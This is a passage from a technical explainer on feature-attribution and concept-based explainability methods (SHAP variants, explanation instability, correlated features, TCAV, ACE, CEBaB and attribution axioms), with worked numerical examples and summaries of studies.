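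The attributions from each of these single orders add up to 7, so completeness holds exactly even when the estimate is far off. Kernel SHAP also forces the total to be correct. With Integrated Gradients, an incorrect total means the steps are too coarse, but a correct total from sampled orders or Kernel SHAP is not evidence of accuracy. The user has to check how much the attributions change with more samples.

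*Decision-Value Attribution in Predict-then-Optimize Systems* (2026) measured this change for eight groups of features. The average error, relative to the size of the true values, was 47% with 16 orders, 34% with 32, and 24% with 64, so halving the error took about four times as many orders. The groups' overall ranking was much easier to recover. Even with 16 orders, the most important group ranked first in 96% of runs.

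The other variants are faster because they use the structure of the model, so they aren't model-agnostic.

| Method | Models it can explain | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | Any | Exact with every mask, otherwise an estimate |
| Sampled Shapley values | Any | Exact with every order, otherwise an estimate |
| TreeSHAP | Decision trees and collections of them | Exact |
| Deep SHAP | Neural networks with supported operations | Approximate |
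| Gradient SHAP | Differentiable models | Approximate |

An input's path through a decision tree depends only on the features tested at the splits it meets. TreeSHAP uses this to work out which masks would lead to each leaf, without running the tree once for each mask.

Deep SHAP works backwards through a network, using a ratio in place of each unit's derivative. The ratio is the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input, both measured between the baseline and the actual network input. For the saturation example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the ratio is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change of 2 in x attributes the whole rise of 1 in f(x) to x.

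Gradient SHAP multiplies each gradient by the difference between the input and a random background row before averaging.

Despite their names, Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP don't always return Shapley values. For the four-pixel strip with a black baseline, both give the Integrated Gradients attributions (0, −0.2, 1.8 and 0) instead of the Shapley values (−0.1, 0, 0.9 and 0.8). Lundberg and Lee derived Deep SHAP by treating the network as linear, but the ReLU units in the strip's network make it nonlinear.

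### Different runs, different explanations

Patel used Kernel SHAP and LIME to explain 120 predictions of a random forest (a collection of decision trees) trained on census data with 12 columns. When each method was rerun on the same person, the median rank correlation between runs was 0.997 for Kernel SHAP and 0.944 for LIME. The three most important features were typically the same in every run. However, Kernel SHAP had the advantage of using 12 times as many model evaluations as LIME.

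Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found much larger variation. They explained a neural network's predictions with Kernel SHAP five times, drawing 100 new background rows each time. On Give Me Some Credit, a large credit dataset, the top feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. A person refused a loan could therefore get a different main reason depending on the run, for the same model and application. On two smaller datasets, the usual top feature stayed in first place in about 96% to 97% of runs.

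The two studies differ largely because their variation came from different sources. Patel's repeats used new masks. Hwang and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 masks, enough to include every mask for the ten features in the credit data. Each run therefore gave exact Shapley values for its own background. The results varied between runs because the backgrounds differed, so drawing more masks wouldn't have reduced the variation.

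A larger background makes the results steadier but takes longer to compute. With 100 background rows, explaining 9,000 predictions from the credit data took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, so 1,000 rows would take roughly ten days. A common shortcut is to use k-means to summarize the training data as a few cluster centres. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the variation between runs but often moved the explanation away from the one based on all the training data, so runs can agree with each other and still differ consistently from that explanation. For a decision tree on the credit data, the top three features differed substantially from the full-data explanation in 89% of comparisons with k-means and 6% with random rows.

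A confident prediction can still have an unstable explanation. On the credit data, explanations of confident predictions sometimes varied more than those of uncertain ones. When several features have similar attributions, a small change in the attributions can alter their order.

Repeating an explanation also gives the user a baseline for judging the effect of other changes. Patel replaced each person's exact age with one of a few representative ages and measured how much the attribution to age changed. With Kernel SHAP, it changed more than it did between ordinary repeats in all six versions of the test, but with LIME it did so in only two. Without the repeats, a reader could have mistaken LIME's random variation for an effect of replacing the ages.

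### Inputs that could not exist

Both methods explain a model using its outputs for artificial inputs. A photograph with half its superpixels greyed out is unlike anything in an ordinary training set. In a table, Kernel SHAP combines values from different people, so it may pair one applicant's age of 19 with another's 30 years of work experience. The model's output for this combination affects the attributions, even though nobody needs it to be correct. Because the explanation depends on behaviour that ordinary use never tests, a developer can build a model that produces misleading LIME and SHAP explanations.

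How a table stores categories can make the problem worse. Many models turn occupation into yes-or-no columns. If LIME changes these columns separately, it creates people with two occupations or none. Patel avoided this by giving the explanation methods one occupation column and converting it inside the model. Averaging can cause a similar problem, since the average of several occupation codes may not match any occupation.

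In tabular data, attributions computed with a fixed baseline can depend on how a category is coded. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, describe a linear model that includes gender and explain its prediction for a man with a baseline of zeros. If 0 means male, gender gets an attribution of zero. If 1 means male, the equivalent model makes the same prediction, but gender gets an attribution of −10 because the baseline person is now a woman. Averaging over background rows removes this dependence.

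### Correlated features

When features depend on each other, the user has to choose between two ways of averaging over the values of removed features. Marginal removal draws these values from the background data without considering the features that are kept. Conditional removal draws only values that fit the kept features, so it wouldn't give a 19-year-old 30 years of experience. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods give the same results only if the features are independent.

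Suppose a model's output is a person's income, measured as the difference from the average, and spending always equals income in the data. For a person with a value of 1 for both, marginal removal attributes 1 to income and 0 to spending. With conditional removal, the expected output is 1 once either feature is known, because each value determines the other. Each feature therefore gets 0.5, although the model never uses spending.

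Marginal removal is better for finding out what the model uses, such as whether it relies on a forbidden input. It has the drawback of creating artificial inputs, but conditional removal would make it harder to distinguish the features the model uses from those that are only correlated with them. Conditional removal suits questions about the data, such as how informative a person's spending is about the model's prediction. It is also harder to compute, because it requires estimating how every set of features depends on the others.

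Neither method identifies which features cause others. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, give an example in which one feature influences a second and both affect the output. Marginal removal misses the first feature's indirect influence through the second, while conditional removal credits the second with part of the first one's effect. Their own method addresses both problems, but it requires a diagram of which features cause which, and few users have one they can trust.

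Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP values with conditional removal, then approximated it with marginal removal, which is easier to compute. Kernel SHAP in the standard SHAP library uses marginal removal. A report that gives SHAP values without naming the removal rule and the background data therefore leaves out an important part of the method.

### When to use LIME, SHAP or gradients

LIME is preferable when the user wants a short list of readable pieces and needs to know roughly where the evidence is. It works well with natural units such as words or text boxes, and a low R² indicates that the linear description is poor. If each piece has a single replacement value, each sample requires only one model evaluation. But LIME's weights don't divide up the output, so a user can't conclude from them that income accounts for a certain share of a person's risk score.

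SHAP is preferable when the attributions have to add up to a total, or when the question involves a comparison with a known group. For example, a lender may want to know why one applicant's predicted risk is higher than the average for recent applicants. If the lender uses those applicants as the background, the attributions add up to exactly this difference. TreeSHAP is the obvious choice for a collection of decision trees because it needs no random masks. For other models with only a few features, Kernel SHAP can run every mask.

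A user who has access to gradients often needs neither LIME nor SHAP. Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions as SHAP, (3, 2, 2), for f = x₁ + 6·x₁·x₂·x₃, although the two methods disagreed on the four-pixel strip. The number of passes Integrated Gradients needs doesn't grow with the number of features. Grad-CAM is usually enough for locating evidence in an image.

Gradients aren't always the better choice, even when they are available. *GRALIS* (Fanale, 2026) cites a 2022 benchmark by Gevaert and colleagues in which Kernel SHAP and LIME did better on some measures of faithfulness and Integrated Gradients did better on others. If the question is how the output changes when whole regions of the input disappear, hiding those regions tests it directly. Gradients are also a poor fit for categories. A network may be differentiable with respect to its occupation columns, but the path Integrated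 Gradients follows from "nurse" to "teacher" passes through inputs that are a mix of the two, while SHAP can switch directly from one occupation to the other.

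## Testing for human concepts with TCAV

A heatmap shows which part of an image affected the class score, but not which property of that part was responsible, as *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) points out. If a heatmap for "zebra" covers the animal's flank, the stripes, short fur, high contrast or horse-like outline could have raised the score, and the heatmap would look the same in each case. A heatmap also describes only one photograph. TCAV tests a named property, such as stripes, across a whole class, but it doesn't show where in an image that property is.

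### From example images to a score

To test whether stripes matter to "zebra", a user works through these steps.

1. Collect images that show the concept, such as striped fabrics and fences, and a set of random images.
2. Run the network on both sets and record the activations at one layer. For a convolutional layer, write every cell of every feature map into one long list.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the concept activations from the random ones.
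4. Take the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept, and scale it to length 1. This is the concept activation vector (CAV), v.
5. For each zebra photograph, compute the directional derivative S = ∇h · v, where ∇h is the gradient of the "zebra" score with respect to the layer's activations.
6. Divide the number of zebra photographs with S > 0 by the total. This is the TCAV score.
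7. Repeat the procedure with new random images and test whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5.

The network needs no retraining, and the concept doesn't have to be one of its classes or appear in its training data.

The simplest way to find a CAV is to subtract the average activations of random images from the average activations of images that show the concept. In a layer with only two activations, if the striped images average (4, 5) and the random images average (1, 1), the difference is (3, 4), and dividing by its length of 5 gives the CAV (0.6, 0.8). For a zebra photograph with the gradient (2, −1), the directional derivative is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. Moving the activations slightly towards stripes raises the class score, so this photograph counts as positive. A photograph with the gradient (1, −1) has a directional derivative of −0.2 and counts as negative.

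The TCAV score counts only the signs of the derivatives, so it ignores the size of the effect. If 60 photographs have a derivative of +0.01 and 40 have −5, the score is 0.6, which suggests mild support for the class. But the average derivative is about −2, so on average the concept counts against the class. Kim and colleagues mention that a different measure could take magnitudes into account. Reporting the average derivative next to the TCAV score takes little extra work, since step 5 already produces the derivatives.

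A high score from one run is weak evidence. If only a linear layer lies between the chosen activations and the class score, the gradient is the same for every photograph, so every direction scores exactly 0 or 1, including one learned from two sets of random images. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if a two-sided t-test rejects an average score of 0.5. In GoogLeNet, the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras at one layer but failed this test.

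A meaningless concept can pass this test because each run replaces the random images but keeps the concept images. If someone labels 50 unrelated pictures "stripes", their average activations will differ by chance from those of typical images, and this difference will persist through all 500 runs. A stricter test builds many fake concepts from random pictures and requires the real concept's average score to lie outside their range. Nicolson and colleagues partly do this by comparing concepts with random CAVs instead of with a fixed score of 0.5.

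### The original experiments

Kim and colleagues tested GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Many results matched common sense, such as the relevance of red to "fire engine", stripes to "zebra" and Siberian huskies to "dogsled". Some associations were less desirable, such as "female" with "apron". Thirty pictures per concept from an image search were enough to show that arms mattered more to "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested. This agreed with earlier visualizations of dumbbells that had an arm attached.

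These results are plausible, but nobody knew the right answers in advance. The most informative experiment in the paper used networks whose behaviour the researchers could check. They wrote a caption into each photograph of a zebra, cab or cucumber, then trained four networks on versions of the data with different amounts of caption noise. With no noise, every cab picture carried the word "cab". At 30% noise, each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random word. A network could learn to read the caption, recognise the object or do both.

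To find out whether each network had learned to use the object or the caption, the researchers tested it on photographs without captions. High accuracy meant the network relied on the object. They then computed TCAV scores for an image concept, made from photographs of the class, and a caption concept, made from captions surrounded by shuffled pixels. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the object, and the image concept scored higher than the caption concept in each. For cucumbers, reliance on the object grew as the captions became noisier, and the image concept's score rose with it.

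The researchers also asked 50 online workers to answer the same question using saliency maps. Each worker saw maps of four photographs at a time, all for one network and made with either Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad. The workers rated the importance of the object and the caption on ten-point scales. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. The two types of map never both led them to the correct answer.

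This is good evidence that people can't reliably read such an answer off a saliency map. It is weaker evidence that TCAV beats gradients, because the experiment compared calculated TCAV scores with workers' impressions of saliency maps. A fairer comparison would have used the sums of the Integrated Gradients attributions inside and outside the caption. The test also covered only three classes, and accuracy without captions is an approximate guide to what a network does when captions are present.

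Kim and colleagues examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the concepts that doctors use for diagnosis had high TCAV scores. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm scored fairly high even though it is a sign of a more severe grade. The network often misclassified grade 1 as grade 2, and this score suggested a cause. The doctor who reviewed the results wanted the network to give these aneurysms less weight for grade 1.

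### Choosing the examples, the layer and the test

The user defines a concept only through examples, so different examples can define a different concept. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that different example datasets led to very different explanations of the same model. They also found that concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain, which makes it doubtful that the network builds the class from the concept. They recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn, and at most 32 of them, because longer explanations were much less useful to people.

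The variety of the images matters more than their number, which has ranged from 10 to 70 per concept in published studies. If all the striped examples are fabrics, the CAV may point towards fabric instead of stripes. Sorting unrelated images by how well their activations align with the CAV is an easy way to check it. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes using a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, probably because CEOs in the example pictures wore suits.

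The negative set also affects what the CAV measures. With random images as negatives, the CAV separates stripes from everything else, while with dotted and meshed textures it separates stripes from other patterns and largely excludes what all patterned surfaces share. Kim and colleagues call this second kind a relative CAV and used it in many of their experiments. It is better for deciding which of several similar concepts matters most. Its score provides little evidence about whether patterns in general matter, so a report should always name the negative set.

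The linear classifier's accuracy on held-out examples can help in choosing a layer. Kim and colleagues found that colours were easy to separate at every layer, while objects became easier to separate in later ones. An accuracy near 50% means that the CAV doesn't represent the concept, and Nicolson and colleagues give 80% to 95% as typical. High accuracy shows only that the layer contains information about the concept. The directional derivatives test whether the class score depends on that information.

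Testing many concepts at many layers produces false positives. Five concepts at five layers make 25 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold about one would pass even if no concept mattered. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.2%. Kim and colleagues divided it only by two. Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explainability for an EEG Transformer Model*, corrected for each experiment as a whole. They compared each concept with 50 random ones and used a rank-based test, because the TCAV scores clearly violated the t-test's assumption of a normal distribution.

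Their study also includes a sanity check that other users could copy. The network distinguished left from right fist movements in recordings of brain activity, and the researchers used recordings of each movement as concepts. As expected, for the left fist class, "left fist movement" had significant positive scores and "right fist movement" had significant negative ones. If a class's own examples don't produce a high score for that class, something is wrong with the setup.

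Eye movements scored negative for the left fist. Madsen and colleagues warn that this doesn't make them evidence for the right fist, since they could add noise that counts against both classes. A TCAV score applies only to the class whose images and class score were used to compute it.

### When a CAV means something else

Nicolson and colleagues studied three ways in which a CAV can mislead even when the user follows every step. They built Elements, a dataset of simple shapes whose colours, textures and positions they controlled, and tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

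The result can depend on the layer. In one Elements network, the concept "cross" appeared to support the class "solid red squares" at one layer and oppose it at the next, although the linear classifiers were more than 93% accurate at every layer. In the ResNet-50, stripes appeared to support "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer but had no effect at earlier ones. Nicolson and colleagues proved that two directions in different layers can have the same effect on every input only if the computation between the layers has a special form that a trained network is unlikely to have. They suggest that each layer represents a different aspect of the concept.

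Complete disagreement was rare. The agreement score ranges from 0, when the layers split evenly between support and opposition, to 1, when they all agree. It averaged 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 on ImageNet. But 23% of the Elements combinations and 14% of the ImageNet ones scored 0.5 or less. In those cases at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the rest, and a user who tested only one layer would have no way to notice.

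A CAV can also pick up a second concept. In one version of Elements, triangles were the only red shapes, and red got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", even though that class doesn't depend on colour. Suppose one activation responds to triangles and another to red, and the class score depends only on the first, with a gradient of (2, 0). A pure CAV for red, (0, 1), gives a derivative of zero. If red examples are always triangles, the CAV might be (0.6, 0.8), which gives a derivative of 1.2.

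The network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably didn't use red. That is likely, but perfect accuracy shows only that the network could do without red. Red was a reliable sign of a triangle in this dataset, so the network could still have used it, and the TCAV score can't show whether it did.

The last problem is that a CAV can depend on where the concept appears in the image. Because step 2 keeps every cell of the feature maps separate, a CAV has its own weights for each part of the image. If the striped examples all have their stripes on the right, the CAV represents "stripes on the right". To detect this, Nicolson and colleagues arranged the CAV's weights back into the layer's grid and computed their overall size in each cell. They also used CAVs for specific positions to test whether a concept's location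 matters to a class. For a class defined as "striped triangles on the left", the CAV for stripes on the left scored high, while the CAV for stripes on the right often didn't differ significantly from random.

| Check | Reason to distrust the TCAV score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the linear classifier on held-out examples | Close to 50% |
| TCAV scores at several layers | Some significantly above the random level and others below it |
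| Cosine similarity between the CAVs of related concepts | Opposites point the same way, or unrelated concepts nearly coincide |
| Size of the CAV's weights in each cell | Large in one area when the concept can appear anywhere |

Nicolson and colleagues applied these checks to a ResNet-50 that detects melanoma in photographs of skin. They trained CAVs for medical concepts, such as irregular blood vessels, with 70 images per concept. The linear classifiers were only 50% to 65% accurate with random images as negatives, and 60% to 75% accurate with images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept. The resulting TCAV scores looked convincing because they agreed across layers and irregular features scored high for the malignant class.

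But the CAVs for "regular blood vessels" and "irregular blood vessels", which ought to point in different directions, were more similar to each other than to the CAV for any other concept. Both had the same negative set, so both probably detected the presence of blood vessels. Nicolson and colleagues decided not to interpret the scores for any of the medical concepts. They would have had no reason to doubt the scores if they had checked only significance and agreement between layers.

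The checks also helped with possible distractions in the photographs, such as dark borders and rulers. The CAV for dark borders had its largest weights at the top of the image, which suggested that the examples might be biased towards borders there. Randomly flipping the examples made the linear classifier more accurate but hardly changed where the weights were largest. The concept "ruler" passed the accuracy check, but its scores supported malignancy at one layer and opposed it at another, so it remained unclear whether rulers influenced the diagnosis.

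### Why the score changes between runs

More random images make the CAV more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved under mild assumptions that its variance falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images, and confirmed this for models of images, tables, text, and images combined with text. But in most of their experiments, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as N grew. A user might still get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and draw opposite conclusions about whether the concept matters.

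This happens because TCAV counts the signs of the derivatives. If a photograph's true derivative is zero, its estimate is positive or negative at random. A larger N brings the estimate closer to zero, but the sign remains random. If many photographs in a class have a true derivative of zero, their signs can flip together because they all depend on the same CAV.

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random images among several runs and averaging the scores. To get a stable CAV rather than a stable score, they recommend a single large run with the difference of averages. This method is about 46 times as fast as logistic regression, according to a study they cite.

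Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, disagree about splitting the images. They recommend using all of them for one CAV and replacing the yes-or-no count with a gradual one. A photograph contributes

Φ(κ · S/τ)

where S is its directional derivative, τ is the standard deviation of S caused by the random choice of examples, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The class score is the average over all photographs. A derivative far from zero, compared with its uncertainty, still counts as nearly 0 or 1, while one close to zero counts as about 0.5.

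Schnoor and colleagues propose two values for κ. With κ = 1, each photograph's contribution is the probability that its true derivative is positive, assuming normally distributed errors and no prior preference for either sign. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the result has the same expected value as an average over s separate runs, but about a third less variance.

They object to splitting the images among several runs because it makes each CAV noisier and pulls the average score towards 0.5. Suppose that, with the full set of images, a photograph's true derivative is two standard deviations above zero. A single run on all the images gives a positive sign 98% of the time. If the images are divided among five runs, each run gives a positive sign only 81% of the time, so the expected score drops from 0.98 to 0.81. Splitting also increases the variance of the score in this case, from 0.022 to 0.030. If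 the true derivative is zero, splitting reduces the variance from 0.25 to 0.05. Splitting the images and averaging the runs therefore helps most with concepts that have little effect, but makes clear effects look weaker than they are.

The method was tested on bird photographs, with ten species, ten attributes and 250 repetitions per setting. Ordinary TCAV scores varied the most, and the version with κ = 1/√(s − 1) varied the least. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed, so the main benefit is a more stable score with a clearer meaning. The evidence comes from the method's inventors, but the argument against hard counting follows from the arithmetic.

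Gradual counting doesn't fully solve the problem of the 60 photographs at +0.01 and 40 at −5, because it accounts for the certainty of an effect and not its size, which the average derivative shows. With κ = 1 and τ = 0.05, each of the 60 contributes 0.58, and the score falls from 0.6 to 0.35. If more examples reduce τ to 0.001, each contributes nearly 1, and the score returns to 0.6.

Smoothing also cannot correct a CAV that points in the wrong direction. In the bird data, some attributes are much more common in certain species, so a CAV learned from all the photographs may partly represent the species. When Schnoor and colleagues computed a CAV that gave each species equal weight, the share of photographs with a positive derivative sometimes changed considerably.

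### Discovering concepts automatically

TCAV can test only the concepts that a user thinks of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) introduced ACE, which finds candidate concepts in the images themselves.

1. Divide about 50 images of a class into superpixels at three resolutions, with 15, 50 and 80 pieces per image. Large pieces capture objects, and small ones capture textures.
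2. Enlarge each piece to the size of a full image, run the network on it and record the activations at one layer.
3. Cluster the pieces by their activations and discard outliers. Each cluster is a candidate concept.
4. Compute a TCAV score for each cluster.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes with Inception V3. They asked about 30 people to pick the odd one out of six image pieces. People were right 99% of the time with ACE's clusters and 97% with concepts labelled by hand, so the clusters were easy to recognise as groups. They were harder to name, and on average 56% of participants described a cluster with the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". A cluster's name is therefore an interpretation, and the TCAV score applies to the image pieces rather than the name.

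Removing the five clusters with the highest TCAV scores made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly. The researchers also pasted pieces from a class's top four clusters at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network still classified more than 80% of these collages correctly. For example, it classified scattered pieces of zebra skin as "zebra", even though nothing in the image was shaped like an animal.

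ACE can also find concepts that a user might never have tested. For "basketball", the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball, and 48 of the 50 training images the researchers inspected contained a jersey. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) credits ACE with using the features of a network trained on ImageNet to automate work that people would otherwise do by going through the clusters by hand. But ACE returns groups of image pieces without names, so a user still has to interpret each group. It also can't isolate a concept that doesn't correspond to a piece of the image, such as symmetry or the number of objects.

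ACE stretches image pieces to the same size, which is a problem when size matters. In factory inspection, for example, a small hole may be normal and a large one a defect. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues, 2023) instead cuts images into equal squares and repeats each square like a tile until it fills the input, which preserves the size of the hole. Square pieces also keep the surroundings of an edge, whereas superpixels tend to cut along it. SPACE selects the squares using Grad-CAM, so it can miss a defect that Grad-CAM does not highlight. ACE suits everyday photographs better, and SPACE suits images taken from a fixed distance.

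### Sensitivity is not a causal effect

TCAV relies on derivatives, which describe only tiny changes, so a score of 0.9 for stripes doesn't mean that removing the stripes would lower the class score. Removing them may also move the activations in directions other than the CAV, and the CAV may partly represent something that accompanies stripes. To measure a concept's causal effect, a user needs pairs of inputs that differ only in that concept.

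Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) collected such pairs in *CEBaB*, a benchmark of restaurant reviews. They paid people to rewrite 2,299 real reviews so that only the opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise changed. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people labelled each text, and for 99% of the edits the majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended. The causal effect of a concept on a single review is the network's output for the edited text minus its output for the original.

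For a BERT language model trained to predict ratings from one to five stars, changing the food from bad to good raised the prediction by 1.90 stars on average, and changing the noise level raised it by 0.75. Human ratings changed by similar amounts, 1.84 and 0.72. For service, the model's rating rose by 1.42 stars but the human rating rose by only 0.98, so the model gave service more weight than people did. A TCAV score couldn't have shown this difference, because it has no units that can be compared with stars.

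The benchmark measured how closely each explanation method predicted these effects. A simple baseline searched for another real review with the desired combination of opinions and used the model's output for that review in place of its output for the edited text. This baseline was the best or joint best method on every measure and always did better than TCAV. Abraham and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the baseline having information that TCAV lacked, namely which way the opinion was supposed to change and predicted labels for all four aspects. TCAV also cannot control for related concepts. If restaurants with good food usually have good service, a CAV for good food will partly point towards good service.

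The comparison used the directional derivatives for individual reviews, not the share of derivatives that were positive, and left out the significance test. It therefore shows that these derivatives poorly predict what happens when a concept actually changes, but it doesn't test the class-level score directly. *LIBERTy* (2026), a newer benchmark for language models, compares explanations of single predictions with individual effects, and global explanations with average effects over the population. It also generates its texts from a fully specified causal model, so the edited versions don't depend on how well people make the edits.

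A user with a few dozen matched pairs can make the same comparison. For example, the user could edit the stripes out of some zebra photographs and measure how much the "zebra" score falls. If the TCAV score is high but the "zebra" score hardly changes, then probably either the CAV represents something other than stripes or the network has enough other evidence to recognize a zebra without them.

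## What the theoretical guarantees settle

Experiments can show that an explanation is wrong, but only for the models and inputs tested. The case for Integrated Gradients and SHAP rests partly on axioms, properties that a method must have for every model and input. The axioms rule out certain errors, but methods that satisfy all of them can still disagree, and no axiom ensures that an attribution predicts what happens when a feature changes.

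### The axioms in plain words

Besides completeness, Sundararajan and colleagues argue for five properties:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero attribution.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however they compute it.
- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output gets zero.
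- Linearity: if a model's output is a weighted sum of two other models' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

The plain gradient breaks sensitivity when a score has levelled off. Implementation invariance matters because training can arrive at different weights that compute the same function. For example, these two small networks always give the same output:

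ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At the input (3, 1), with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. Deep SHAP gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. It inherits this fault from DeepLIFT, an earlier method that also replaces derivatives with ratios of finite changes. When these ratios are combined across layers, the result generally depends on how the network is divided into layers, which isn't true of derivatives.

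In the table, "no" means that some network breaks the property.

| Method | Completeness | Sensitivity | Implementation invariance | Dummy | Linearity | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, with signs | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LIME | No | Yes | Yes | Not always | Not always | Not always |
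| SHAP, exact values with a fixed baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TCAV | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Sarpong and Commey published a similar table that differs in a few places. They don't credit the plain gradient with symmetry, even though two interchangeable features with equal values always have equal derivatives. They credit Grad-CAM with linearity, but its ReLU step breaks that property. In the earlier example with a cat and a dog, the two classes had opposite weights, so the Grad-CAM heatmap for the sum of their scores is blank, while the sum of their separate heatmaps marks both animals.

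LIME has "not always" entries because it masks pieces at random and selects only a few for the explanation. The random masks can give a small weight to a piece the network ignores, and the selection step can keep one of two interchangeable pieces and drop the other.

The entries for SHAP also depend on the variant. Conditional removal violates the dummy property, which requires that a feature the model ignores get no credit. This is why spending received half the credit in a model that used only income. Without conditional removal, sampling feature orders preserves the property exactly, because adding an ignored feature doesn't change the output in any order. Kernel SHAP with a sample of masks doesn't guarantee it.

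The axioms don't apply to TCAV because they concern methods that divide one prediction among its input features. TCAV returns one number for a concept and a class, so it has no feature attributions to sum and no baseline. It would also fail any natural version of implementation invariance, because its score depends on activations, which can differ between networks that compute the same function.

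### Two uniqueness results

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. Local accuracy is the same property as completeness. Missingness means that features absent from the input get zero attribution. Consistency means that a feature's attribution doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features. The Shapley values are unique only for a given method of removing features. Marginal and conditional removal each have their own, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either method.

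An older proof, published by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, shows why only one attribution can satisfy completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity. The model's output for any set of features, minus its output with none, can always be written as a weighted sum of simple functions, each of which equals 1 when every feature in some group is on and 0 otherwise. For each function, dummy gives zero to features outside the group, and symmetry and completeness divide the 1 equally among those inside. By linearity, a feature's attribution is the weighted sum of its shares. In the earlier example f = x₁ + 6·x₁·x₂·x₃, the first term gives 1 to x₁ and the second gives 2 to each feature, so the total is (3, 2, 2).

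Path methods accumulate gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues stated that Integrated Gradients, which uses the straight line, is the only path method that satisfies symmetry. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) explain in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that this claim needs an extra condition. The symmetry axiom applies only when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. A method could follow the straight line in those cases, change the features one at a time in all others, and still satisfy the axiom.

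To single out Integrated Gradients, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when a feature changes units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. They prove that among path methods whose paths never reverse direction in any feature, Integrated Gradients is the only one that satisfies both this requirement and symmetry. Suppose the input is (1, 3) and the baseline is zero. Measuring the second feature in units three times as large turns the input into (1, 1), where symmetry forces the path to be straight. Changing the units back keeps it straight.

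Completeness, linearity and dummy don't separate Integrated Gradients from Shapley values, since both satisfy all three. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restate an earlier result that adds a fourth condition, that no feature gets a negative attribution if the output never falls on the way from the baseline to the input. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy all four conditions are exactly the averages of path methods. Integrated Gradients is the case with a single path, and Shapley values average over n! paths, one for each order of the n features.

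### Different answers for the same prediction

The model min(x₁, x₂) outputs the smaller of two features. For the input (1, 3) and a baseline of zeros, the output is 1. Integrated Gradients gives attributions of (1, 0), Shapley values give (1/2, 1/2), and occlusion gives (1, 1).

On the straight path used by Integrated Gradients, x₂ is always three times x₁, so x₁ alone determines the output and gets all the credit. The Shapley calculation uses only the four combinations of present and absent features. The output is zero unless both are present, so whichever feature is added second raises it by 1, and each feature's average contribution over the two orders is 1/2. Removing either feature lowers the output by 1, so occlusion attributes 1 to each, for a total of 2 when the output is only 1.

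Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the first two answers somewhat subjective. A second model, the product x₁·x₂/3, gives the same outputs as the minimum for all four combinations, so its Shapley values are also (1/2, 1/2). The Integrated Gradients attributions change from (1, 0) to (1/2, 1/2), because the two models differ along the path. Integrated Gradients therefore breaks consistency, because the attributions differ even though every feature adds the same amount to every set in both models. However, this lets it distinguish two models that Shapley values can't. Integrated Gradients uses only the model's behavior along the path, so it doesn't account for behavior elsewhere, including the effect of removing x₂.

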